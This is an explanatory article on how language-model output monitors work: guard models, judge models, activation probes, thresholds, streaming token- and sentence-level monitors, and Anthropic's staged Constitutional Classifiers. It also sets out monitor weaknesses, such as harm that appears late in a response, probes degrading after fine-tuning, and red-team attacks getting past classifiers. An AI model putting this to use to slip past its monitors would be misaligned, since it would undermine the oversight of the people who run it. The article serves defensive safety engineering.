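# Monitoring the output of language models with classifiers and judge models

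## What an output monitor is and how it reaches a verdict

An output monitor is a system that reads the text a language model generates and decides whether to let it pass, stop it or send it for review. Most monitors look for harmful content, such as instructions for a crime. Some look for wasted computing power, where a model generates far more text than its task needs. Companies add monitors because they cannot rely on training alone. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that current methods of training a model to refuse harmful requests are not robust enough. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents classifiers as one layer of defence on top of training.

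A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model takes in the user's prompt and the output so far, called the prefix, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one token and appends it to the prefix, and the cycle repeats. A reasoning model uses the same process to write first a reasoning trace, the intermediate text in which it works through the task, and then its final answer.

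A monitor can act before, during or after generation. Before generation it can read only the prompt. During generation it can score the response repeatedly as it grows and cut it off midway. After generation it can read the whole response, but the user must either wait for the check or see the text first. Anthropic's commercial service intervenes during generation. When a classifier steps in, a streamed response from Claude 4 or a later model ends with the stop reason "refusal", according to Claude Platform Docs' *Handle streaming refusals*. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one version that judges complete text and another that classifies each token as it arrives.

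A monitor that reads text also has a window, which limits how much it can read at once. Meta trained its first Llama Guard model on sequences of 4,096 tokens, which had to hold both the written safety policy and the conversation.

### One response, three kinds of monitor

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. A judge model is a general language model prompted to give a verdict on another model's text. A probe is a small classifier whose input is the monitored model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes to produce each token, rather than its text.

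The line of guard models starts with *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, December 2023). The paper illustrates its system with a short exchange that can serve as an example for all three kinds of monitor. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant tells the user to go to the zoo and steal one.

Llama Guard receives this exchange inside a longer prompt, which also contains an instruction to assess either the user or the assistant, a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, and the required answer format. The right answer is "safe" if the instruction is to assess the user, because the question breaks no rule. If it is to assess the assistant, the right answer is "unsafe", followed on the next line by the code for criminal planning. Meta's red team (staff who try to provoke bad behaviour from models) labelled 13,997 prompts and responses, and Inan and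 colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of them. In some training examples, they deleted the violated category from the list and changed the label to "safe", so that the model would learn to apply the categories listed in the prompt rather than a fixed definition of harm.

The verdict word comes with a probability, and much of a guard model's usefulness lies there. Llama Guard is itself a language model, so before writing its first token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A vocabulary runs to tens of thousands of tokens, but, as *SelfGrader* (2026) points out, a monitor can restrict its attention to the few that stand for verdicts. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens for Llama Guard, which makes the comparison easy:

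score = p(unsafe) / (p(safe) + p(unsafe))

Suppose the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.72 and "safe" 0.24, with the remaining 0.04 spread over other tokens. The score is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.24) = 0.75.

A score is good for ranking outputs from less to more suspicious, but a score of 0.75 doesn't necessarily mean a 75% chance that the reply is harmful. The score also depends on the mix of training data. The Qwen Team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples in the training data made its guard more permissive, so that some borderline texts moved from unsafe to safe. An operator who wants to use scores as probabilities has to check them on labelled data.

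Guard models have multiplied since 2023. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compares 33 monitoring systems, including Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which explains its verdicts.

A judge model needs no special training. The operator writes a policy, pastes in the tiger exchange and asks for a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and a few borderline examples. The model reasons through these before giving its verdict, which can be as simple as 1 for a violation or 0 for none. gpt-oss-safeguard falls between a traditional classifier and a judge model, because OpenAI fine-tuned it for classification,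 but did so by training it to follow whatever policy the operator supplies. An operator can change a judge model's policy by editing the text, whereas a traditional classifier has to be retrained, because it is not given the policy and learns it from thousands of labelled examples.

That flexibility takes more computing power. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. It also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A judge model that returns only a word or a digit also gives no score, so an operator who wants it to be stricter has to reword the policy and check the effect. When Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with GPT-4, they could not compute average precision for GPT-4 because that measure needs a score for every example.

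On clear-cut cases, the choice between a guard and a judge seems to depend mainly on speed. Waibl and colleagues gave both kinds 1,000 harmful and 300 benign responses, together with their prompts. The leading group, which included guards and judges, caught 94% to 96% of the harmful responses, with no significant difference between the two kinds. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version took 0.13 seconds per response, while GPT-5.2, prompted as a judge, took 1.12 seconds and cost about eleven times as much. Another judge, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, cost only slightly more than Qwen3Guard. The test deliberately left out borderline content, where one would expect a large general model to be worth the extra time.

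A probe handles the tiger reply quite differently. As the monitored model writes each token, it produces a long list of numbers at each of its layers. The probe takes the list from one layer or a few, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a report on Anthropic's own safeguards, write the simplest version as

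p(harmful | prefix up to token t) = σ(w · x_t + b)

where x_t is the list of activations at token t, w and b are what the probe learned in training, and σ is the sigmoid function, which does the squeezing. Ideally the value stays low over "go to the zoo" and climbs at "steal".

Because the monitored model has already computed x_t, the probe adds almost no computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that a 12.6-million-parameter probe takes under a millisecond when run beside an 8-billion-parameter model. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Sing Team, reports an overhead of less than 0.5% for a probe that scores every token, and the team has released versions for 29 open models. Kramár and colleagues found that their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted as a judge, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. However, they tested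 only on prompts and only for cyber misuse.

A probe is tied to the model it was trained on. Someone who rents a closed model through an interface cannot attach one, since the provider keeps the activations. A probe may also stop working when its model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, updated the models and measured the probes' AUC again. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Compressing the model's numbers to save memory lowered AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, a common method that takes little compute, did so in 43%. Duan could repair the damaged probes without new labels, so this looks more like a maintenance burden than a fatal flaw, but an operator has to know when a probe needs repair. A guard or judge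 reads text, so it carries over from one model to the next.

### From a score to an action

A score does nothing until somebody sets a threshold, the value at which the monitor raises an alarm. In the simplest arrangement there is one threshold and one action: above it the system stops the response, below it the response goes through. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, list the usual actions after an alarm as halting generation, passing the case to a stronger checker, or calling in a human. (They use Llama Guard's probability of "safe", so their alarm sounds when the number falls below the threshold. The logic is the same.)

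With two thresholds, a filter can send uncertain cases for review as well as allow or refuse others. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for prompts in Bangla, refuses a prompt when its unsafe score reaches 0.43. If the score is lower, the filter sends the prompt for review when the classifier's uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the most likely label, reaches 0.45. It allows all other prompts. The same rule would work for outputs.

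Where to put the threshold depends on three quantities. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of truly bad outputs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are truly bad. Take an invented batch of 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad and 900 acceptable, and run one monitor over it at three settings:

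| Threshold | Bad outputs flagged (of 100) | Acceptable outputs flagged (of 900) | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 9 | 60% | 1% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 45 | 80% | 5% | 64% |
| 0.2 | 95 | 180 | 95% | 20% | 35% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 catches 20 more bad outputs but also stops 36 more acceptable ones. Lowering it again to 0.2 catches only 15 more bad outputs and adds 135 false alarms. The monitor's ability to tell good outputs from bad is the same at all three thresholds. Recall therefore means little without a false alarm rate, since a monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Precision depends on how common bad outputs are, and in live traffic they are usually much rarer than one in ten, which lowers precision sharply.

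The best threshold depends on what an alarm triggers and how the operator defines harm. A low threshold is acceptable if an alarm only triggers a second check, but may not be if it cuts off a paying customer mid-sentence. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which the operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode), so it works like a threshold with two positions. On Aegis, a public set of labelled prompts, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. On ToxicChat, another public set, loose mode scored higher, with 82.8 against 68.9, because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

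### Live traffic and safety tests

Developers also use judge and guard models to measure how often a language model produces harmful text. They collect thousands of its responses in a test and have a judge or guard model grade them. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use of judges for evaluation from their use as a defence.

Cunningham and colleagues used both live classifiers and a separate grader. The classifiers monitored exchanges with Claude and determined whether to block them. The grader identified which responses obtained by hired testers were harmful, so that the team could measure how well the classifiers held up. Language models wrote a list of criteria for each test question, and further model calls counted how many criteria a response met. A response counted as harmful if it scored at least half of what a model without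 safeguards scored.

A grader operates under easier conditions than a live monitor. It reads finished text, can go over it several times, and sometimes has the correct answer. In one experiment by Schirmer and colleagues, OpenAI's o3-mini graded solutions to mathematics problems by comparing them with the known answers, while the live monitor had to judge each step without them. A live monitor also has limited time and gets no feedback on whether its verdicts were right.

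When a live monitor misses a harmful response, that response reaches a user, and when it raises a false alarm, a user loses a legitimate answer. Even a small flag rate affects many exchanges when traffic is heavy. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the share of production traffic that their system flags from 0.38% to 0.05%, or from 3,800 to 500 exchanges per million.

When a monitor is used as a grader, its mistakes don't block anyone, but they can skew the measured rate of bad outputs. At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor in the table would flag 125 of the 1,000 outputs, giving a measured rate of 12.5% when the true rate is 10%. At 0.8, the measured rate would be 6.9%, making the tested model look safer than it is.

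## Judging text that is not finished

Most training labels describe a finished response. A monitor that works during generation has only a prefix, and the prefix of a harmful response is often harmless. Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car, and a training set contains two answers that begin with "There are several ways to open a locked car." The first goes on to recommend a locksmith, while the second explains how to steal a stranger's car unnoticed. The labellers correctly mark the first answer safe and the second unsafe, but neither label describes the opening sentence on its own.

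### Copying the final label back

The simplest way to train a live monitor is to cut each response into prefixes and give every prefix the label of the full response. The shared opening then occurs twice in the training data, once with the label 0 (safe) and once with the label 1 (unsafe). Classifiers usually learn by minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the score moves away from the label. If the monitor gives the opening a score of p, the two copies together cost

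−log(1 − p) − log(p)

which is smallest at p = 1/2. The two inputs are identical, so a larger or cleverer classifier cannot do better on this pair. More generally, if m out of n responses with the same opening are unsafe, the best score for that opening is m/n. On neutral text the monitor therefore learns the mix of its training data, which usually contains far more harmful responses than live traffic does. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, give the extreme case: copied labels mark openings such as "I" or "The" as unsafe whenever they begin an unsafe response.

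Another option is to train a classifier on complete responses only and run it on prefixes anyway. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on complete responses. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses, was 92.75 on complete text and 78.60 when it scored every prefix. Recall on harmful responses rose from 92% to 98%. Macro F1 fell because false alarms rose from 7% to 37% of benign responses, even though the system flagged a response only after ten high-scoring prefixes.

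Established guard models have the same problem. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested several on their own test set, StreamSafe. WildGuard-7B scored an F1 of 95.4 on complete responses, but when it checked the same kind of response piece by piece, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. Some of this would happen with any monitor, because repeated checks give a response more chances to set off a false alarm.

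Training on complete responses can also make a monitor slow to flag unsafe content. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) warns that a verifier trained only on labels at the final token may classify finished responses accurately but still miss unsafe content early on. It proposes adding labels at randomly sampled positions in each response, with a teacher model marking where the unsafe content begins. Anthropic keeps whole-response labels for its probes but uses a loss that weights tokens unequally. The remedies below differ mainly in where the labels for unfinished text come from.

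### Labels for single tokens

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, which they trained with a label on every token. It is a Qwen2.5 model with a small scorer in place of the output layer that predicts the next word. It takes the prompt and the response up to the current token and scores how harmful that token is. The system stops generation once k tokens, not necessarily adjacent, have scored above a threshold. Li and colleagues chose k = 4 using validation data.

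The training signal has three parts. The first compares each token's score with that token's label. The second trains an extra scorer, which the team discards afterwards, to predict the label of the full response from its last token. The third ties the two together:

L_logic = −log(1 − c_hol + c_hol · c_tok)

Here c_hol is the score for the full response and c_tok is the highest score of any token in it. The penalty becomes very large if the full response scores near 1 but no token does, and vanishes if the full response scores near 0. Without this third part, the macro F1 of the 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 97.91 to 92.53.

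With all three parts, the versions with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters reached macro F1 scores of 95.64, 97.91 and 97.45. These scores are about level with those of classifiers that read complete responses, and better at the largest size. The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average, and stopped more than 80% of them within the first 30% of their tokens. Raising k from one token to ten increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98 and lowered recall from about 0.99 to 0.91.

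### What the 18% depends on

Both the training and test data come from FineHarm, a dataset Li and colleagues assembled of about 29,000 prompts with responses. They took responses from an existing safety dataset and generated additional harmful ones with an uncensored model. A language model then split each response into sentences and labelled every sentence harmful or harmless. Within the harmful sentences, a rule based on parts of speech marked nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful, but not words such as "of" and "the".

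A harmful token in FineHarm is a content word in a sentence that a language model classified as harmful. In "steal the car", for example, both "steal" and "car" get the label. The *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that labels made this way are a poor ground truth for exactly where harm begins, and *Kelp* (2025), which presents a rival streaming monitor, notes how heavily the Streaming Content Monitor depends on them. The Streaming Content Monitor's F1 scores do not show whether it stops where harm begins, because Li and colleagues computed them per response. A stop anywhere in a harmful response counts as correct, even if it comes before the harm.

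The position and density of the harm matter even more. By the dataset's own counts, a typical harmful response in FineHarm has about 21 sentences and 416 words. About 46% of the sentences are harmful, and the harmful words are spread roughly evenly throughout. The average stopping point of 18% is about 75 words into such a response, or not quite four sentences. If each sentence had an independent 46% chance of being harmful, only about one response in twelve would have no harm in its first four sentences. One harmful sentence is enough for the monitor, because it contains about 14 words labelled harmful and the monitor needs four tokens. An average stop that early is roughly what one would expect from data in which harm usually appears within the first few sentences.

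The 18% figure should not apply to long outputs in which the harm comes late. If the first harmful sentence comes 90% of the way through, a monitor that reacts to harm cannot stop the response before then, and a stop at 18% would be a false alarm on a response that happened to turn harmful later. The number of tokens between the start of the harm and the stop might stay similar for longer outputs, but the 18% figure does not measure it.

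The F1 score would probably fall as well, because the count of tokens marked harmful never resets, so false marks add up over a long response. Suppose the monitor wrongly marks one harmless token in a thousand, independently of the others. A harmless response of 500 tokens then has a 0.2% chance of getting at least four such marks. At 5,000 tokens, the chance is 73%. Real errors cluster, so the actual percentages would differ.

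Some direct evidence of premature stops comes from *NExT-Guard* (2026), for which human annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to intervene before that token, which the paper attributes to reactions to keywords. This evidence is limited, because the paper proposes a competing monitor and the sample includes only responses in which the unsafe passage was easy to locate. Still, a monitor trained on FineHarm's labels could easily learn to react to individual words.

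The harmful content in FineHarm is spread along the response, but according to the *SingProbe Technical Report*, most unsafe responses turn harmful near the beginning, so test sets contain few examples with a long safe opening. The Sing Team built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, to check whether a monitor raises no alarm until the risk appears and then flags it promptly.

### Labels from sampled continuations

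Another way to label a prefix is to have language models finish it many times and judge the completed texts. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Alibaba's guard that classifies each token, gets its training labels this way. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen Team takes a response already labelled unsafe or controversial and cuts it after each token. Several models continue each prefix, and the version of Qwen3Guard that reads complete text judges the continuations. A prefix becomes a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations are unsafe or controversial.

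That test alone would flag too many prefixes, because some models produce harmful continuations from almost any beginning. So a large judge model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, also checks whether the candidate prefix is already unsafe, regardless of what might follow. The boundary is the first token at which both tests flag the prefix. All tokens before it are labeled safe, and the boundary token and all later ones take the label of the full response. The sentence about the locked car would still be labeled safe under this rule, since it contains nothing harmful itself.

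The finished monitor is a Qwen3 model with two small classifiers on its last layer, one for the user's prompt and one for the response. For each new response token, it outputs a label of safe, controversial or unsafe, plus a category of harm, and the system raises an alarm after two flagged tokens in a row. Reading only prefixes lowers accuracy somewhat. On English responses, the 8-billion-parameter version averages an F1 of 81.1, compared with 83.9 for its counterpart that reads complete text.

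The Qwen Team also tested whether the monitor flags a response at the right place. Annotators agreed too rarely on single tokens, so they marked the first unsafe sentence instead. In 813 responses without reasoning traces, the first flag fell inside the marked sentence nearly 86% of the time. Responses with reasoning traces were harder, and the monitor caught about 67% of them within the first 128 tokens.

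Kavumba and colleagues use sampled continuations to predict harm. Their monitor, StreamGuard, does not look for a boundary. For a prompt x and a prefix y₁…y_t, it tries to predict

V(x, y₁…y_t) = E[ O(x, y₁…y_t followed by ỹ) ]

where ỹ is a possible continuation, O is a safety judge that gives the completed response a score from 0 to 1, and E is the average over likely continuations. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so the team estimates it from M samples:

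v_t = (1/M) · Σ O(x, y₁…y_t followed by ỹ_m)

The main setup uses 16 continuations for each prefix (M = 16), four from each of four Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and Qwen3Guard scores them. If four of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest score 0, the training target for that prefix is 0.25. At the last token, the target is the label of the full response. In live use, the trained monitor reads the prompt and the text so far and outputs a risk score at each token, without sampling continuations.

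A copied label is an estimate from a single continuation, the one in the dataset. The naive method uses sixteen samples, so its target reflects the behaviour of actual models rather than the dataset's mix of safe and unsafe responses. The opening about the locked car would get nearly the same target in both training examples, and that target would be low if most continuations recommend a locksmith.

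The target then depends on which models write the continuations. When Kavumba and colleagues sampled only from Llama 3 8B, the monitor intervened on time in 93.8% of unsafe responses, compared with 85.9% when they sampled only from Qwen2.5 7B. A monitored model that is much safer or much less safe than the sampled ones would have a different true risk at the same prefix. Another objection, one of principle, is that a monitor that predicts harm will sometimes cut off a response that would have turned out harmless, and the user cannot show that it would have.

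On the Qwen Team's 813 responses, the 8-billion-parameter StreamGuard intervened on time in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode intervened on time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. Their false alarm rates on benign responses that share vocabulary with unsafe requests were almost the same, at 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. However, an alarm counts as on time if it comes by the end of the marked sentence, which is the first sentence in 91% of these responses. The test therefore shows little about how either monitor behaves over a long harmless opening.

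### Checking a sentence before releasing it

SentGuard checks larger pieces of text and keeps each one in a buffer, hidden from the user, until the check is done. When the monitored model completes a piece, SentGuard reads the user's prompt and the whole response so far, including the new piece, and outputs "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". The model writes the next piece during this check. If the verdict is "safe", the user sees the new piece. Otherwise, the system can stop the response before the user sees that piece. In the main tests, "uncertain" counted as unsafe.

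The paper calls these pieces sentences, but the software splits text at commas as well as at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks. An average piece has about ten tokens, so "chunk" is more accurate.

Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 56,000 full and partial conversations from StreamSafe's training portion. For each unsafe response, they located the earliest sentence with unsafe evidence. They labelled up to two prefixes ending before that point as safe, and up to three ending just after it, along with the full response, as unsafe. For each safe response, they labelled one early prefix and the full text as safe. On WildGuardTest, a public test set, adding prefixes to training on full responses raised the share of unsafe responses caught within the first two chunks from 61% to 89%.

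Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of unsafe responses within two chunks and interrupted an average of 7.41% of safe ones. The false alarm rate ranged from about 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF. The two chunks are counted from the start of the response rather than from where the harm begins, so in a response with a long harmless opening, this measure would record a premature alarm as a success. Like the 18%, the 90.5% applies to responses that go wrong early.

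ResponseGuard (Na, 2026, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*) is a 2-billion-parameter guard for text and images that monitors an answer sentence by sentence and is tuned to intervene early. Na trained it on an existing set of labelled examples. It gives a verdict in about 68 milliseconds without writing any reasoning, which is fast enough to reread the answer after each sentence. A guard that reasoned first took about ten seconds per verdict, too slow for this use.

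In the streaming test, ResponseGuard interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way through the answer. At the same threshold of 0.5, it also interrupted 28.5% of benign answers. That figure includes answers the guard would have flagged even when complete and answers that looked suspicious only at the start. An operator could hardly use that setting to cut off live conversations. Na explains the early stops by saying that the content of a harmful answer is set in its first sentence or two, so this result also depends on harm appearing early.

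### Token, sentence or full response

The table compares the three step sizes for a response of 160 tokens, the average length in the latency test by Yu and colleagues. In this comparison, the sentence monitor uses a buffer and the token monitor does not.

| | Every token | Every chunk of about ten tokens | Full response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait before text appears | None | One chunk and one check | The whole generation, if the system holds the text back |
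| Monitor calls | 160 | 16 | 1 |
| Stability | One word can tip the score | Each verdict covers a whole phrase | One verdict with all the context |
| Harmful text the user sees | Everything up to the alarm | None of the flagged chunk, but any harm missed earlier | None if held back, all of it if streamed |

Frequent checks can add little delay if the model keeps writing while they run. A SentGuard check takes 36 milliseconds, so 16 checks would add 576 milliseconds if generation paused for each. In a simulation by Yu and colleagues, the model wrote the next chunk during each check, and the added delay was only 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the model wrote chunks faster than SentGuard could check them, and the delay rose to about 103 milliseconds. Token monitors can also keep up with generation. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds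 per decision, always less than the time an 8-billion-parameter model took to write a token.

A monitor needs more computation if it starts again at each check. A guard that re-reads the whole response after every ten tokens processes 10 + 20 + … + 160 = 1,360 tokens of response text to monitor a 160-token response. Qwen3Guard-Stream keeps its earlier computation and processes each token once, so the computation it needs grows almost linearly with the length of the response.

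The evidence that larger steps make decisions more stable is weaker than the argument for it. Yu and colleagues argue that single tokens carry too little meaning for stable decisions, and *FreoStream* (2026) lists the blocking of sensitive but benign text as a common weakness of streaming monitors. Yet across the five test sets in the SentGuard paper, Qwen3Guard-Stream's false alarm rate averages 9.3%, not far above SentGuard's 7.4%, and it is lower than SentGuard's on two of the sets. Early detection differs much more, with Qwen3Guard-Stream at 70% within two chunks and SentGuard at 90.5%. Because the evaluation revealed responses one chunk at a time, it did not fully test how a token monitor behaves between chunks.

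A monitor that checks every token can still hold text back, so the size of the step doesn't determine how much harmful text the user sees. The Qwen Team combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a 40-token buffer and a procedure that, after an alarm, rolls the response back and has the model try again, up to five times. With reasoning switched off, the share of a small Qwen3 model's responses that a judge model rated safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. The added wait was, on average, about the time it takes to generate 70 tokens.

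## Reading the prompt with the response, and screening in stages

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic has published how two generations work, one from 2025 and one from January 2026, along with the results of paying outsiders to try to break them. The second generation evaluates each response together with its prompt. It also screens traffic in stages, running a compute-intensive classifier only on what a lighter one has flagged.

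### The 2025 system

The name comes from a "constitution", a list in plain language of permitted and restricted content. In the example in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid help with acquiring restricted chemicals. To produce training data, the team used a language model that had been trained to help but not to refuse. It wrote requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The team translated and paraphrased these examples for variety, then added model-generated attacks and harmless text from contractors. If the rules change, Anthropic can generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

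The team trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier ran on the prompt before generation began. The output classifier ran on the response alone and estimated at each token whether the full response would be harmful. Its training labels were whole-response labels copied to every prefix, which causes the problem with harmless openings described in the previous section. During training, the team gradually replaced each token's own score with the highest score so far. This matches live use, where a system can't undo the decision to cut off a response.

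About 183 active testers submitted 113 reports on the first prototype, and no report contained answers to all ten target questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model's. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for it to be deployed. A second version, built on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and limited to chemical weapons, let through fewer than 5% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 86% for the model on its own. It used 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

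Sharma and colleagues also measured what each part contributed, using prompts sampled from the testing programme. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding an input classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The output classifier therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier.

### One classifier for both sides

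A response that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to a particular request. In later tests, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could exploit the separation between a classifier that saw only the prompt and one that saw only the response, so they replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with its prompt.

The exchange classifier first scores the prompt by itself. As the model writes, the classifier scores the response in batches of tokens, each time in the context of the conversation. It reuses its earlier computation instead of reprocessing the whole conversation for every batch. The team didn't need a new training method, because they ran their standard input classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, on prompts and responses together.

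The drawback was a 50% increase in computing costs, because a Haiku-sized model replaced the smaller model that had monitored the response in the older system. The team set both systems to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. Testers then found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier about half as often per query as in the older system.

### A cheap stage before a costly one

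A cascade recovers the cost. A cheap first stage reads everything and passes on a fraction f of exchanges to a second stage. If the two stages cost c₁ and c₂ per exchange, the average cost is

c₁ + f · c₂

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first stage was an internal model about a third the size and cost of the second, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. Roughly 10% of traffic reached the second stage. With c₂ set to 1, the first stage costs about 0.33 per exchange and the second adds 0.10, so the first stage accounts for about 77% of the total.

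The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The updated second-stage classifier by itself reduced compute by a factor of three, so screening in stages accounts for only the remaining factor of about two.

Staging also reduces the harm from false alarms at the first stage. If that stage flags a harmless exchange, the second stage usually lets the response through, so the mistake uses some extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal. An operator can therefore set the first threshold far lower than would be tolerable for a classifier that refuses on its own.

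The first stage also needs a low threshold because the second stage cannot correct its misses. If the first stage flags 98% of harmful exchanges and the second flags 95% of those, the cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. Even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 98%. Cunningham and colleagues set their first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from their internal attack data.

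### Training the probe

With most of the cost in the first stage, the obvious next step was a cheaper first stage. The 2026 production system uses a linear probe. For each token t, it joins the activations from every layer of the guarded model into one long list x_t and computes

z_t = w · x_t + b

This number, called a logit, is positive when the probe rates "harmful" as more likely and negative when it rates "harmless" as more likely. As before, σ turns it into a probability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe of this kind on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

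During training, the team averages the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16

One odd word then has little effect on the average, which is high only if the probe detects signs of harm across a stretch of text. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens gave worse results.

The labels still describe whole exchanges, so the probe faces the same problem with harmless openings as the 2025 output classifier. Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

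L = Σ_t a_t · BCE(y, σ(z̄_t)), where a_t = exp(z̄_t) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s)

Here y is the label of the exchange (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), and BCE is the cross-entropy penalty from the previous section. The weights a_t add up to 1. Because they grow exponentially with the logit, nearly all the weight falls on the tokens that the probe considers most harmful. (The full formula divides the logits by a temperature, which the team set to 1.)

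Suppose a harmful response has 100 harmless tokens followed by 20 harmful ones, and the probe scores both parts correctly, with an averaged logit of −4 on the opening and +4 on the rest. With equal weights, the mean penalty would be 3.35, nearly all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's score up. With the softmax weights, the opening receives 0.17% of the total weight and the penalty is about 0.02, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring the opening as harmless.

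By contrast, the softmax weights increase the penalty for false alarms. If the probe wrongly gives a logit of +4 to the last 20 tokens of a harmless response of the same length, the penalty is about 4.0 with softmax weights, compared with 0.68 with equal weights. The larger penalty suits a live monitor, where one alarm can end a response. The softmax weights also stop the score of an opening shared by harmful and harmless responses from drifting towards the mix of labels in the training data, because harmless responses pull that score down and harmful ones hardly pull it up.

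On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe let more attacks through when the team removed either the averaging or the weighting, and the most when they removed both. The full version let through about 1.4%, which was better than the small first-stage text classifier and almost as good as the fine-tuned Haiku 4.5. The 2025 method of training on the highest score so far did worse than the full version.

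In live use, the probe replaces the 16-token average with an exponential moving average,

e_t = α · z_t + (1 − α) · e_{t−1}

where α is a constant between 0 and 1. Old tokens fade gradually instead of dropping out after 16 steps. The two averages behave similarly, but this one needs only the previous value in memory, whereas the other needs the last 16 scores.

### Combining two classifiers that err differently

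The probe alone does not refuse anything in the production system. When its score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives +2 (a probability of 88%) and the text classifier gives −3 (5%), the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or 44%. The threshold then determines whether the response goes through. The second stage can outweigh the probe, but a strong signal from the probe still affects the combined score.

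Keeping the probe's score makes sense only if it contains information that the text classifier lacks. Suppose each classifier's score is off by a random error with variance s², and the two errors have correlation ρ. The error of their average then has variance

s² · (1 + ρ) / 2

If the classifiers always make the same mistakes (ρ = 1), averaging their scores doesn't reduce the variance. At ρ = 0.9 the variance falls by 5%, and at ρ = 0.5 by 25%. Adding a weaker classifier that errs on different exchanges can therefore help more than adding a stronger one that errs on the same exchanges.

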